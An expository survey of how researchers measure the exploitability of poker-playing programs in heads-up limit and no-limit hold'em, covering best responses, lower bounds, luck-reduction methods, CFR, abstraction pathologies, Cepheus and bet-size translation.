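# Measured exploitability of strong poker agents in no-limit hold'em

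## The game, the best response and how exploitability is measured

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker in which a player may bet any number of their remaining chips. Computer scientists use it as a test problem for games with hidden information. Since 2007, research groups and independent programmers have entered programs that play it in the Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC).

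Exploitability is the usual measure of how far a poker strategy falls short of perfect play. It is the average amount the strategy loses per hand to an opponent who knows it completely and plays as well as possible against it. A strategy with zero exploitability does not lose to any opponent in the long run. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for the no-limit game, so researchers build opponents that look for weaknesses, then report how much those opponents win.

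### The rules

A hand begins with two forced bets. The dealer pays the smaller one, called the small blind, and the opponent pays double that amount, called the big blind. Each player then receives two private cards from a 52-card deck, so there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible private hands. A round of betting follows, in which the dealer acts first. Three shared cards (the flop) then come face up, followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. The dealer acts last in these later rounds.

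On each turn, a player can fold, which gives the pot to the opponent, call, which matches the opponent's chips (a check, if there is nothing to match), or raise. If nobody folds, the players show their cards, and the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. Players choose the size of their bets in no-limit hold'em, whereas in limit hold'em, the older test game, the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets a round.

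Most published measurements concern the version of the game that the ACPC has used since 2010. Its blinds are 50 and 100 chips, and each player starts with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds (Johanson, 2013, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*). A bet must be at least one big blind, and a raise must be at least as large as the previous bet in that round, but a player may always bet everything. Both stacks reset to 20,000 after each hand, so no hand depends on earlier ones. The players swap seats every hand.

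Researchers state winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/h or mbb/g. Poker players more often count big blinds per 100 hands, and one big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb/h. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/h, which poker players considered a huge margin.

### Strategies, ranges and equilibrium

A strategy gives a probability for every legal action at every decision point. A decision point consists of what the player can see: their own two cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Game theorists call it an information set because it groups all the situations the player cannot tell apart. The probabilities matter in poker because a player who bet only with strong cards would reveal, by betting, that their cards were strong.

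Anyone who knows a player's strategy can work backwards from the betting to the cards. The result is the player's range, the probability that they hold each of the possible private hands. It starts out uniform over the hands that the visible cards allow. When the player takes action $a$ in public situation $s$, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hand $h$ by the chance that the player would have taken that action with it:

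$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}$$

Suppose a player always raises with a pair of aces and raises a quarter of the time with a seven and a two of different suits. There are 6 ways to hold the aces and 12 ways to hold the seven and two, so the weak hand is twice as likely before the raise. After the raise, the weights are 6 and 3, so the aces are twice as likely. Lisý and Bowling (2016) point out in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that a tester with access to the strategy can do this calculation exactly, without grouping similar hands together.

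Write $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ for the average winnings of the player in seat 1 when that player uses strategy $\sigma_1$ and the opponent uses $\sigma_2$. One player's gain is the other's loss, so $u_2=-u_1$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player game of this kind the most that seat 1 can guarantee equals the least to which seat 2 can hold it:

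$$v_1=\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

This number is the value of the game for seat 1, and the value for seat 2 is $v_2=-v_1$. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, explains that every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same value, so it doesn't matter which one a player uses, and that a player who uses equilibrium strategies in both seats cannot lose on average to anyone. Both properties fail with three or more players. Different equilibria can then have different values, and players who each follow a different one may all do badly.

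### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that wins the most against one fixed, known opponent strategy. For seat 2 against $\sigma_1$ it is

$$b_2(\sigma_1)=\arg\max_{\sigma_2}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

and the exploitability of $\sigma_1$ is the amount by which it then falls short of the value of the game:

$$\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1)=v_1-u_1(\sigma_1,b_2(\sigma_1))$$

Rock-paper-scissors shows all of this in small numbers. A win earns one point and a loss costs one. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the value is zero. Now suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent has three pure replies:

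- Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for +0.25 a round.
- Rock wins a quarter and loses a quarter, for 0.
- Scissors wins a quarter and loses half, for −0.25.

The best response is paper every time, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round. Mixing in the other two moves would lower the winnings. Schmid proves more generally that there is always a best response that makes a definite choice at each decision point, even when the strategy it exploits is random.

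An opponent who plays the equilibrium, choosing each move a third of the time, gains nothing extra from the rock-heavy player. The gains and losses cancel, so a match between them ends level, apart from luck, and doesn't reveal the weakness. The rock-heavy player even wins 0.25 a round against somebody who always plays scissors. Always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would take a full point every round. A best response measures how exploitable one particular player is, and it may be very weak against anybody else.

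### Two seats, and the price of always folding

The two seats in poker are not equal, because the dealer acts last in three of the four rounds. In no-limit hold'em nobody knows what that advantage is worth, so the formula for $\varepsilon_1$, which contains $v_1$, looks unusable.

Averaging over both seats removes the problem. An agent has a strategy for each seat, and whatever value one seat has, the other has the same value with the sign reversed. In the sum $v_1+v_2$ they cancel, which leaves only the winnings of the two best responses. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, therefore define the exploitability of an agent as

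$$\varepsilon(\sigma)=\frac{u_2(\sigma_1,b_2(\sigma_1))+u_1(b_1(\sigma_2),\sigma_2)}{2}$$

Suppose an agent loses 50 mbb/h to its best response as dealer and 250 mbb/h in the other seat. If the dealer's seat is worth 100 mbb/h, roughly its value in limit hold'em, the agent falls 150 short of the game's value in each seat. If the seat is worth only 80, the shortfalls are 130 and 170. The average shortfall is 150 either way, which is also the average of the two losses, 50 and 250.

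Some papers report the sum over seats, which they call NashConv, without dividing it by two, so identical results look different. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) list a player who always folds at 1.50 big blinds. The revised version by Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) lists the same player at 1,500. Lisý and Bowling give 750 mbb/h for the same player.

A player who always folds loses the small blind of 500 mbb as dealer. In the other seat, the opponent raises and the player folds, losing the big blind of 1,000 mbb. Across the two seats, the average loss is 750 mbb and the sum is 1,500. No opponent can win more, since a player who always folds never puts in another chip. Before comparing figures from two papers, it is worth checking what each gives for always folding, if it gives anything.

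Always folding is also a useful yardstick. If a program's exploitability is above 750 mbb/h, then against its worst opponent it would do better to throw away every hand. The scale runs a long way beyond that. Consider a player who never folds and never raises, only calls. Lisý and Bowling work out the reply: wait until all five public cards are out, then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens on about half of the hands, and the bet then wins three times in four. With 200 big blinds at stake the gain is

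$$\tfrac12\times\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right)\times 200=50$$

big blinds a hand, or about 50,000 mbb/h.

By this measure the caller is about 67 times worse than the folder, though few poker players would describe the difference that way. Exploitability measures only the worst case, and doesn't reflect how hard a weakness is to find. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play, which makes it as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers, Bard and colleagues found a similar case in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with one private card for each player. They stopped an equilibrium-finding program after seven iterations, and the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 1.01, compared with 1 for always folding. Yet the partly trained strategy was considerably harder for their learning program to exploit.

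### Why nobody can compute it for no-limit

The textbook way to find a best response is to work backwards from the end of the game. At each possible ending, the tester computes the value of each of its own private hands against all the hands the agent might hold, weighted by the probability that the agent would have played that way with them. Moving back up the tree, the tester adds up the values wherever the agent acts or cards are dealt, and takes the highest value wherever the tester acts. One pass from each seat gives the agent's exact exploitability.

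One pass visits every state of the game, though. Johanson and colleagues put limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10^17 states, which would take ten years at three billion states a second. They found a way around this for limit, by sharing calculations between states. Johanson later counted both games exactly:

| | Limit hold'em | ACPC no-limit since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Game states | 3.162 × 10^17 | 6.311 × 10^164 |
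| Decision points | 3.194 × 10^14 | 6.375 × 10^161 |
| Decision points after merging equivalent suits | 1.380 × 10^13 | 2.755 × 10^160 |
| Memory to solve by standard CFR | 523 terabytes | 1.094 × 10^138 yottabytes |

Researchers usually round the number of decision points to 10^14 for limit and 10^160 for no-limit. In either row, no-limit has about 2 × 10^147 times as many as limit. At three billion states a second, a single pass through the no-limit game would take around 7 × 10^147 years, which is too long for any reuse of calculations to make feasible.

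The exponent exaggerates how complicated the game is to play. In 2009 the ACPC used blinds of 1 and 2 with stacks of 400, which is also 200 big blinds, and that game has about 10^48 decision points. The organisers then multiplied all the chip counts by 50. This greatly increased the number of possible bet sizes, although, as Johanson remarks, a program gains little by distinguishing a bet of 99 from a bet of 101 when the stacks are 20,000. Even for the smaller game, the exact calculation would take about 10^34 years.

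The last row of the table refers to counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the family of methods behind most strong poker programs. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced it. The program plays against itself repeatedly. At each decision point it keeps a running total for every action, called the regret, of how much more it would have won by always taking that action there, weighted by the probability that the opponent's play and the cards lead to that point. In the next iteration it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −2, it raises three quarters of the time, calls one quarter and never folds; if none is positive, it picks at random. The strategy in any single iteration may be poor, but the average over all iterations approaches an equilibrium.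 Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret after $T$ iterations is at most a constant times the number of decision points divided by $\sqrt{T}$, and that if both players' average regrets are below $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by departing from the average strategies. A standard version stores two numbers for every action at every decision point, so solving the full no-limit game would take yottabytes of storage. Programs for no-limit therefore solve a much smaller approximation of the game, or solve parts of it during play.

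### Lower bounds

What remains possible is to play against the agent and count the winnings. A best response wins the most by definition, so for any legal strategy $\tau$ that a tester might use in the two seats,

$$\frac{u_2(\sigma_1,\tau_2)+u_1(\tau_1,\sigma_2)}{2}\le\varepsilon(\sigma)$$

If the tester wins 400 mbb/h on average, the agent's exploitability is at least 400 mbb/h. This lower bound is valid even if the tester's method is crude. For example, local best response, the test used for many of the published figures, looks only one action ahead.

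A legal tester may know every probability in the agent's strategy and use them to compute the agent's range after each bet, since exploitability already assumes an opponent with that knowledge. The tester must not see the agent's actual cards or the cards still to come. A program that saw these cards could win more than any best response, so its winnings would not bound the agent's exploitability.

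A tester's winnings give only a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. For example, a tester that may call or fold but never bet will break even against an opponent who always calls, because both players check every hand to the end. That opponent's true exploitability is about 50,000 mbb/h.

We learn even less when the tester loses. Exploitability can never be below zero, because an opponent who played an equilibrium in both seats would at least break even. A result of −300 mbb/h therefore adds nothing to what we already knew. The agent may be nearly perfect, or the tester may be bad at finding its weaknesses, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Timbers, Bard and colleagues cite a case in which local best response scored anywhere from −867 to 46 mbb/h against the same fixed strategy, depending on which bet sizes the experimenters let it use. Only the score of 46 is informative,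 because it shows that the strategy has at least a small weakness.

Lower bounds on exploitability can't establish which of two agents is more exploitable. If a tester takes 200 mbb/h from one program and 900 from another, the first could still be more exploitable, because the tester may have missed its worst faults. Lisý and Bowling argue that an agent that does substantially better against the same test is likely to be closer to equilibrium. That seems reasonable for programs built in similar ways, but less so when one of them works on a different principle or when its designers tuned it against the test.

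### Luck, and how researchers take it out

The bound applies to the tester's true average winnings, but a run of hands gives only a noisy estimate of them. Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that a limit hold'em player with an edge of 0.01 bets per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Winnings vary more in no-limit. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, simulated no-limit matches with stacks of 100 big blinds and found a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand. With that much variation, it takes about 65,000 hands to estimate a win rate to within 100 mbb/h either way. Claudico's match against the professionals lasted 80,000 hands, and its loss was only borderline statistically significant.

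AIVAT, the method in that paper, estimates how much of each result was luck and removes it. It needs a rough estimate of what each situation is worth and the strategy of at least one player, usually the program's. Each time cards are dealt or that player makes a random choice, AIVAT takes the average estimated value over every possible outcome, subtracts the estimated value of the actual outcome, and adds the difference to the result. A player who catches a lucky card thus has some winnings deducted. Because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes are known, these corrections average out to zero however poor the value estimates are, so they reduce the noise without shifting the expected result. AIVAT also replaces the one hand the program actually held with an average over all the hands in its range. In the simulations it cut the standard deviation by 68%, against 18% for an earlier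 method that corrected only for the cards. By the same arithmetic as before, about 6,300 hands are then enough instead of 65,000. The result is a more precise estimate of how the program did against the opponent it faced. Against a human professional, this is still a match result, and it measures exploitability no better than the raw chip count did.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show that the guarantee holds only if the value estimates are settled before anyone looks at the hands, a condition that went largely unremarked for years. They took 10,000 published hands from the matches of Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and used an optimiser to choose the estimates afterwards. With those estimates, all fourteen players, human and machine, appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, which is impossible in a game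 where one player's gain is another's loss. By changing the optimiser's target, they could "prove" both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. They stress that the original Pluribus results were correct. They also propose giving less weight to hands where the value estimates are uncertain, which cuts the number of hands needed by up to 43.0% but may bias the corrected result.

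## Exact measurements in limit hold'em, 2009 to 2015

In 2011, limit hold'em became the first full-sized poker game in which researchers could compute exploitability exactly. Before then, they solved an abstraction, a smaller version of the game, and used the solution to play the real one. To shrink the game, they sorted hands of similar strength into groups called buckets and made the strategy treat every hand in a bucket alike. Better algorithms and hardware allowed more buckets each year.

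A best response was easy to compute within an abstraction. Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007), in *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*, built a program with five buckets per betting round. A best response limited to the same buckets and simplified betting won about 11 mbb/h from it. A best response with ten buckets and the full betting rules won 65. They took the modest increase as a sign that finer buckets of this kind would add little more. But 65 was a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because a real opponent can tell all their hands apart.

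### When a finer abstraction is worse

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested the assumption that a finer abstraction gives a less exploitable strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a game with two kings, two queens and two jacks, because it is small enough to solve exactly. In one abstraction, both players knew their own private card but learned only whether the shared card matched it. The first player's resulting strategy was exploitable for 359.9 thousandths of a bet per hand in the real game. When the researchers made the abstraction coarser by merging jacks and queens, so that each player knew only whether they held a king, exploitability fell to 272.2.

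Adding bet sizes could also make a strategy more exploitable. In a no-limit version with 12 chips each, a strategy solved with all-in as the only bet was exploitable for 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised the figure to 373.3, while allowing four bet sizes lowered it to 94.0.

Waugh and colleagues explain how this can happen with a game small enough to work through by hand. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry is what the row player wins:

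| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The row player's best strategy is to choose B eight times in nine, which guarantees about 5.33. If an abstraction leaves only B for the row player and only c for the column player, the row player must play B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. Adding A to the row player's options refines the abstraction. Against c, A wins 8 and B wins 5, so the solution is now to play A every time. In the full game, the column player answers with d, and the row player wins nothing.

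Giving the opponent extra options can also make the solved strategy worse in the full game. If the column player has only a and b, any strategy that chooses B at least 5/8 of the time is a solution for the row player, and guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. If the column player also has c, the only solution is to choose B 6/11 of the time, which guarantees about 3.27. Each strategy is optimal in the smaller game it was solved for, which leaves out d.

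Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction never increases that player's exploitability in one case, when the opponent in the solved game has no abstraction. In Leduc, a player who couldn't see their own card until the shared card arrived was exploitable for only 219.3 after training against an opponent with no abstraction, compared with the 359.9 above. Storing such an opponent for full-sized poker took too much memory. Waugh and colleagues expected the pathologies to be common in larger poker games, but nobody could check at the time.

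### A best response in about a day

Johanson and colleagues made the check possible in 2011, with four changes to the textbook best-response calculation. None of them involves any approximation.

The textbook method recalculates the agent's range at each ending for every hand the tester might hold. Most of this work is repetition, because the agent can't see the tester's cards. Johanson and colleagues instead walk the tree of public events, the bets and shared cards that a spectator would see. They pass the agent's whole range down the tree as a list of up to 1,326 probabilities and return a list of values, one for each hand the tester might hold. On the tester's turn, they pick the best action separately for each hand. They estimate that this change alone made the calculation 110 times faster, because it avoids repeated lookups in a large strategy, which are slow.

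The second change speeds up the showdown calculation. With all five shared cards out, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million comparisons. Because the winner depends only on which hand ranks higher, the calculation instead sorts the hands from weakest to strongest and goes up the list once, tracking the probability that the agent holds a weaker or a stronger hand. Suppose the agent has a weak hand with probability 0.2, a medium one with 0.5 and a strong one with 0.3. A tester's hand that beats the first two wins 0.7 of the time and loses 0.3, for an average gain of 0.4 times the amount at stake. For the next hand up, the calculation only has to update these two probabilities.

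The two players can't hold the same card, so for each of the tester's possible hands, the calculation subtracts the agent's hands that contain either of the tester's cards. It then adds back the one hand that contains both, because it has subtracted that hand twice. This gives the same result as comparing all pairs and is 7.7 times faster.

The calculation also treats suits as interchangeable. No suit outranks another in poker, so a flop of three hearts plays just like the same ranks in spades, and only 1,755 of the 22,100 possible flops are strategically different. The calculation evaluates one flop from each group of equivalent flops and multiplies the result by the group's size, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This works only if the agent also plays the same way when the suits are swapped.

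Finally, the work splits into independent parts, because once the agent's range at the start of a flop is known, play on other flops doesn't affect the calculation. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, so there are 7 × 1,755 = 12,285 parts for each seat and 24,570 in all. At about 4.5 minutes each, they take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

### What the competition bots could lose

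Johanson and colleagues began with trivial players. A player that always folds loses 750 mbb/h, as in no-limit, one that always calls loses 1,163, and one that always raises loses 3,698. Always calling loses much less than the roughly 50,000 it loses in no-limit because the rules of limit hold'em cap the bets.

They then measured seven entrants in the 2010 ACPC whose programmers agreed to take part. The competition ranked limit programs by total winnings in the bankroll event and by repeatedly eliminating the weakest program in the run-off. CPRG (2010) lists the top three in each. CPRG is the University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group, which entered the programs named Hyperborean. The table shows these placings, each program's exploitability, and its result against Rockhopper, the run-off winner, with a 95% confidence interval.

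| Program | Placing | Against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off version | 3rd, run-off | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | 2nd, bankroll | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2nd, run-off | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1st, run-off | | 300 |
| GS6 | below 3rd | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | 1st, bankroll | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | below 3rd | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

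Among the top three agents in the run-off, the most exploitable finished first and the least exploitable finished third. PULPO, which won the bankroll event, could lose more than half as much as a player who always folds. Its win is less surprising because it was designed to win more from weak opponents, even if that made it more exploitable.

The ranking by exploitability sometimes agrees with the ranking by competition results. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports a second round of measurements on four entrants from 2012. Slumbot, by the independent programmer Eric Jackson, was the least exploitable at 91 mbb/h and also won both events. The other three ranged from 106 to 324 mbb/h.

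A common rule of thumb among professionals is that a strong player should aim to win 50 mbb/h. Even the best of the 2010 programs could lose at more than two and a half times that rate. But Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win that much without already having the program's complete strategy.

They also measured the strategies inside Polaris, the Alberta program that narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. Johanson calls the 2008 match the first meaningful victory of a poker program over human professionals. The raw result was not statistically significant, but he argues that Polaris earned the win, based on an analysis that removed much of the luck.

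In 2008 Polaris switched between five strategies named after colours. Pink was an ordinary solution of an abstraction with 266 million decision points, with an exploitability of 235 mbb/h. The researchers altered the payoffs before solving for the other four, to produce a more aggressive style. Orange, for example, came from a game that paid 7% extra on every win. Orange and Peach had exploitabilities of 227 and 228 mbb/h. Red and Green, which used a smaller abstraction, had exploitabilities of 257 and 264, compared with 267 for the ordinary solution of that abstraction.

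Each strategy solved for altered payoffs was slightly less exploitable than the solution for the true payoffs at the same abstraction size. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may have hidden some of the errors due to abstraction. They measured the five strategies separately, without the rule that Polaris used to switch between them. Polaris beat the professionals even though each of its strategies could lose about a third as much as always folding.

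### Solving an abstraction for too long

The pathologies from Leduc were not common in limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues split five buckets into ten, and six into twelve, and exploitability fell slightly both times. Across four ways of grouping hands, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies.

Running CFR for longer led to a form of overfitting. Its strategy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the abstract game, but exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then began to rise slowly. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for the ten-bucket abstraction behind Alberta's 2007 entry. Exploitability reached a low of 277 mbb/h after 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose to 305. With a different grouping of hands in an abstraction of about the same size, it rose from 241 to 289.

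Their remedy, CFR-BR, relies on the safe case that Waugh and colleagues had identified. One player uses the abstraction and learns by CFR, while the opponent plays the full game without abstraction. A complete strategy for that opponent would take 140 terabytes. CFR-BR avoids storing it by having the opponent learn by CFR only in the early betting rounds. For the rest of the hand, the program picks shared cards at random, computes the opponent's best response from there, uses it for one update and discards it. When the opponent uses CFR for only the first two rounds, it needs about one gigabyte of memory.

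CFR-BR reduced exploitability from 305 to 93 mbb/h in the ten-bucket abstraction and from 289 to 61 mbb/h in the other abstraction. The buckets were unchanged, so most of the earlier exploitability had come from the strategy the solver produced within them. CFR-BR also generated a two-bucket strategy that fits on a floppy disk and, at 218 mbb/h, is less exploitable than five of the seven programs from 2010.

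Although they were less exploitable, CFR-BR's strategies lost to the ordinary CFR solutions of the same abstractions by between 17 and 26 mbb/h. They also lost more than the CFR solutions did to Hyperborean's 2011 entry, which used an abstraction a hundred times larger. An equilibrium of the abstract game can't lose to any other strategy in that abstraction, and CFR-BR gives up some of that advantage to limit its worst-case losses to opponents outside it.

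CFR-BR eventually reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/h in Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction, which had 5.8 billion decision points. Johanson hoped that a still larger abstraction might reach 1 mbb/h. In 2012 he tried one that kept every distinct hand separate until the river, on a machine using over a thousand processor cores and about two terabytes of memory. It reached 26.6 mbb/h and was barely improving. He concluded that this kind of abstraction would not reach 1 mbb/h at any size he could run.

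### Cepheus

The next attempt, which produced Cepheus, used no abstraction. The Alberta group and the programmer Oskari Tammelin announced Cepheus in *Science* in January 2015. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of that article, describes the method. Ordinary CFR would need 262 terabytes for the full game, even with four-byte numbers. The team rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them about 13 to 1, which brought storage under 11 terabytes, spread over the disks of a computer cluster.

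They also replaced CFR with Tammelin's variant, CFR+. In ordinary CFR, an action that keeps doing badly builds up a large negative regret, and the program won't play it again until later gains have cancelled all of it. If an action has a regret of −100 and starts gaining 1 per iteration, this takes about 100 iterations. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so the program can play the action again as soon as it starts gaining. CFR+ also updates the whole game at each iteration, while most versions of CFR update only a sample of it. In practice, its latest strategy kept getting closer to equilibrium, so they didn't need to average the strategies from all iterations.

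The cluster had 200 machines with 24 cores each, and one iteration took about an hour. After 1,579 iterations, 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb/h, which the group confirmed with the 2011 best-response method. Taking the two seats separately also showed that the value of the game for the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h.

An exploitability of 0.986 isn't zero, so the group called the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy achieves the value of the game from the start of a hand, without necessarily being the best reply to every mistake. "Essentially" rests on a calculation about human lifetimes. Imagine somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always makes the best response to Cepheus. That is about 61 million hands. Results in limit hold'em have a standard deviation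 of around 5 big blinds per hand, and a normally distributed result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its average one time in twenty. The threshold is therefore

$$\frac{1.64\times 5}{\sqrt{200\times 12\times 365\times 70}}\approx 0.00105$$

big blinds, or about 1 mbb/h. Against a strategy less exploitable than that, even this perfect opponent has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing a lifetime behind. The cut-off is a convention, of course. Two computers could play a hundred times as many hands, and the same formula would then give a threshold of 0.1.

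Bowling and colleagues also measured how much the older programs lost to Cepheus, a nearly perfect player. Each program played two million hands against it.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 (Pink) | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
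| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 is the exception to the downward trend. Its exploitability was 441, up from its predecessor's 267, although it did slightly better against Cepheus. Its makers solved a very fine abstraction in separate fragments, a technique with no guarantee on exploitability. The 2011 paper's chart of Alberta's entries shows a steady decline, but it doesn't include the 2009 program.

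### What this suggested about no-limit

Johanson considered it "entirely infeasible" to solve no-limit outright, as the Alberta group had solved limit, which left abstraction as the remaining approach. He describes the field's working assumption that larger and better abstractions give less exploitable strategies in practice, although no theory supports it and the Leduc results contradict it. The limit results supported this assumption well. Extrapolating from them would have suggested that a leading no-limit program was exploitable for perhaps a few hundred mbb/h, well below the 750 for always folding, and that the figure would fall as abstractions grew.

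None of the limit measurements had tested a choice of bet sizes. The exact evidence on bet sizes came from Waugh and colleagues' 12-chip game, where adding a pot-sized bet made the strategy much worse. Mistakes also cost more in no-limit, because a player can lose up to 200 big blinds in a hand of the ACPC's no-limit game, compared with at most 24 in limit hold'em.

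## No-limit bots built by solving a smaller game, 2010 to 2016

As in limit hold'em, programmers built the strongest no-limit programs of these years by using some form of CFR to solve an abstraction, a smaller version of the game. Johanson calls the procedure Abstraction-Solving-Translation. Besides sorting hands into buckets, they had to choose a few bet sizes to allow. During play, the program finds the situation in the smaller game that most resembles the real one and looks up what to do there. Each step gives an opponent who knows about it a way to exploit the program.

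### Merging hands

Tartanian7, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the no-limit competition in 2014. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) describe how they built it in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*. Before the flop, Tartanian7 kept all strategically different hands separate, because the 1,326 private hands reduce to only 169 types when hands that become identical by swapping suits count as one. For later rounds, the researchers sorted the 1,755 distinct flops into 60 groups. Within each group, they sorted the private hands into 500 buckets on each of the flop, turn and river, for a total of 30,000 buckets per round. By the river there are at least 117 million strategically different combinations of private and public cards, so the average bucket held at least about 3,900 combinations.

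The program also discarded some information from earlier in the hand. King-three and king-four are different hands before the flop, but the difference hardly matters after a flop of king, jack and nine. Tartanian7 could put both in one bucket at that point and use the saved memory for distinctions that mattered more. CFR isn't generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when players discard information this way, but programs that do so have consistently beaten programs that don't.

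Merging different hands into one bucket can make a bot call when it should fold. Suppose an opponent bets the size of the pot. A call risks one pot to win two, so it is profitable if the hand wins more than a third of the time. If a bucket contains two equally common hands, one that wins 45% of the time and one that wins 25%, the bucket wins 35% on average, so the solver learns to call with both. Calling with the weaker hand loses a quarter of the pot on average, while folding loses nothing more. Merged hands often come from different boards, which the opponent can see. On boards where the bot can only have the weaker kind of hand, the opponent can bet more of their good hands and profit from the bot's bad calls.

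Hands of equal strength can also differ in how well they work as bluffs. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015) gives the example of a board with the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. A three and a two are worthless on this board unless both are spades, so the three and two of clubs go into the bottom bucket together with the three of spades and two of clubs. But a player who holds the three of spades knows that the opponent can't have it, which leaves the opponent 36 possible flushes instead of 45 and makes a large bluff more likely to succeed. A program that merges these hands can't choose the better one to bluff with.

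### Choosing bet sizes and solving the game

The simplest betting abstraction is fcpa, which allows a fold, a call, a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. The competition winners allowed more. Claudico, the successor to Tartanian7, had hand-picked sizes that went down to a tenth of the pot in some situations. Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 entry from Carnegie Mellon, allowed its opponent more bet sizes than itself. This let Brown and Sandholm (*Baby Tartanian8*, 2016) leave out bets they considered poor while still preparing a reply in case the opponent made one. They chose the sizes based on which bets smaller programs used most. Because the two players had different options, Brown and Sandholm had to solve two games, one for each seat, and keep half of each solution.

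Tartanian7's abstract game had 6.6 × 10^10 decision points, compared with about 10^160 in the real game. It was six times larger than any earlier no-limit abstraction, and solving it took 1,200 hours on 961 processor cores. Baby Tartanian8 took about two million core hours. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) reports that Eric Jackson's Slumbot used about 250,000 core hours and two terabytes of memory. Lisý and Bowling judged that recent competition programs were generally close to equilibrium within their abstract games, so most of the programs' remaining faults came from the abstraction and from play outside it.

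### Reading a bet the bot has no entry for

An opponent can bet any amount, and most amounts are off-tree, meaning absent from the abstract game, so the program needs a translation rule. The early competition programs always treated a bet as the closest size in the abstraction, a rule that Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) call hard translation in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*. Closeness here is a ratio, so a bet of 20 is as close to 10 as to 40.

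They tested a bot with the fcpa menu in the competition game of the time, which had blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $1,000. Suppose the dealer makes a pot-sized raise to $6 before the flop and the other player calls. The pot is now $12, and each player has $994 left. The bot has entries for a check, a bet of $12 and a bet of $994. Their rule counted a check as a bet of $1, so it treats every bet from $4 to $109 as a bet of $12. An opponent can therefore bet $109 with a strong hand and $4 with a weak one, and the bot will respond to both the same way.

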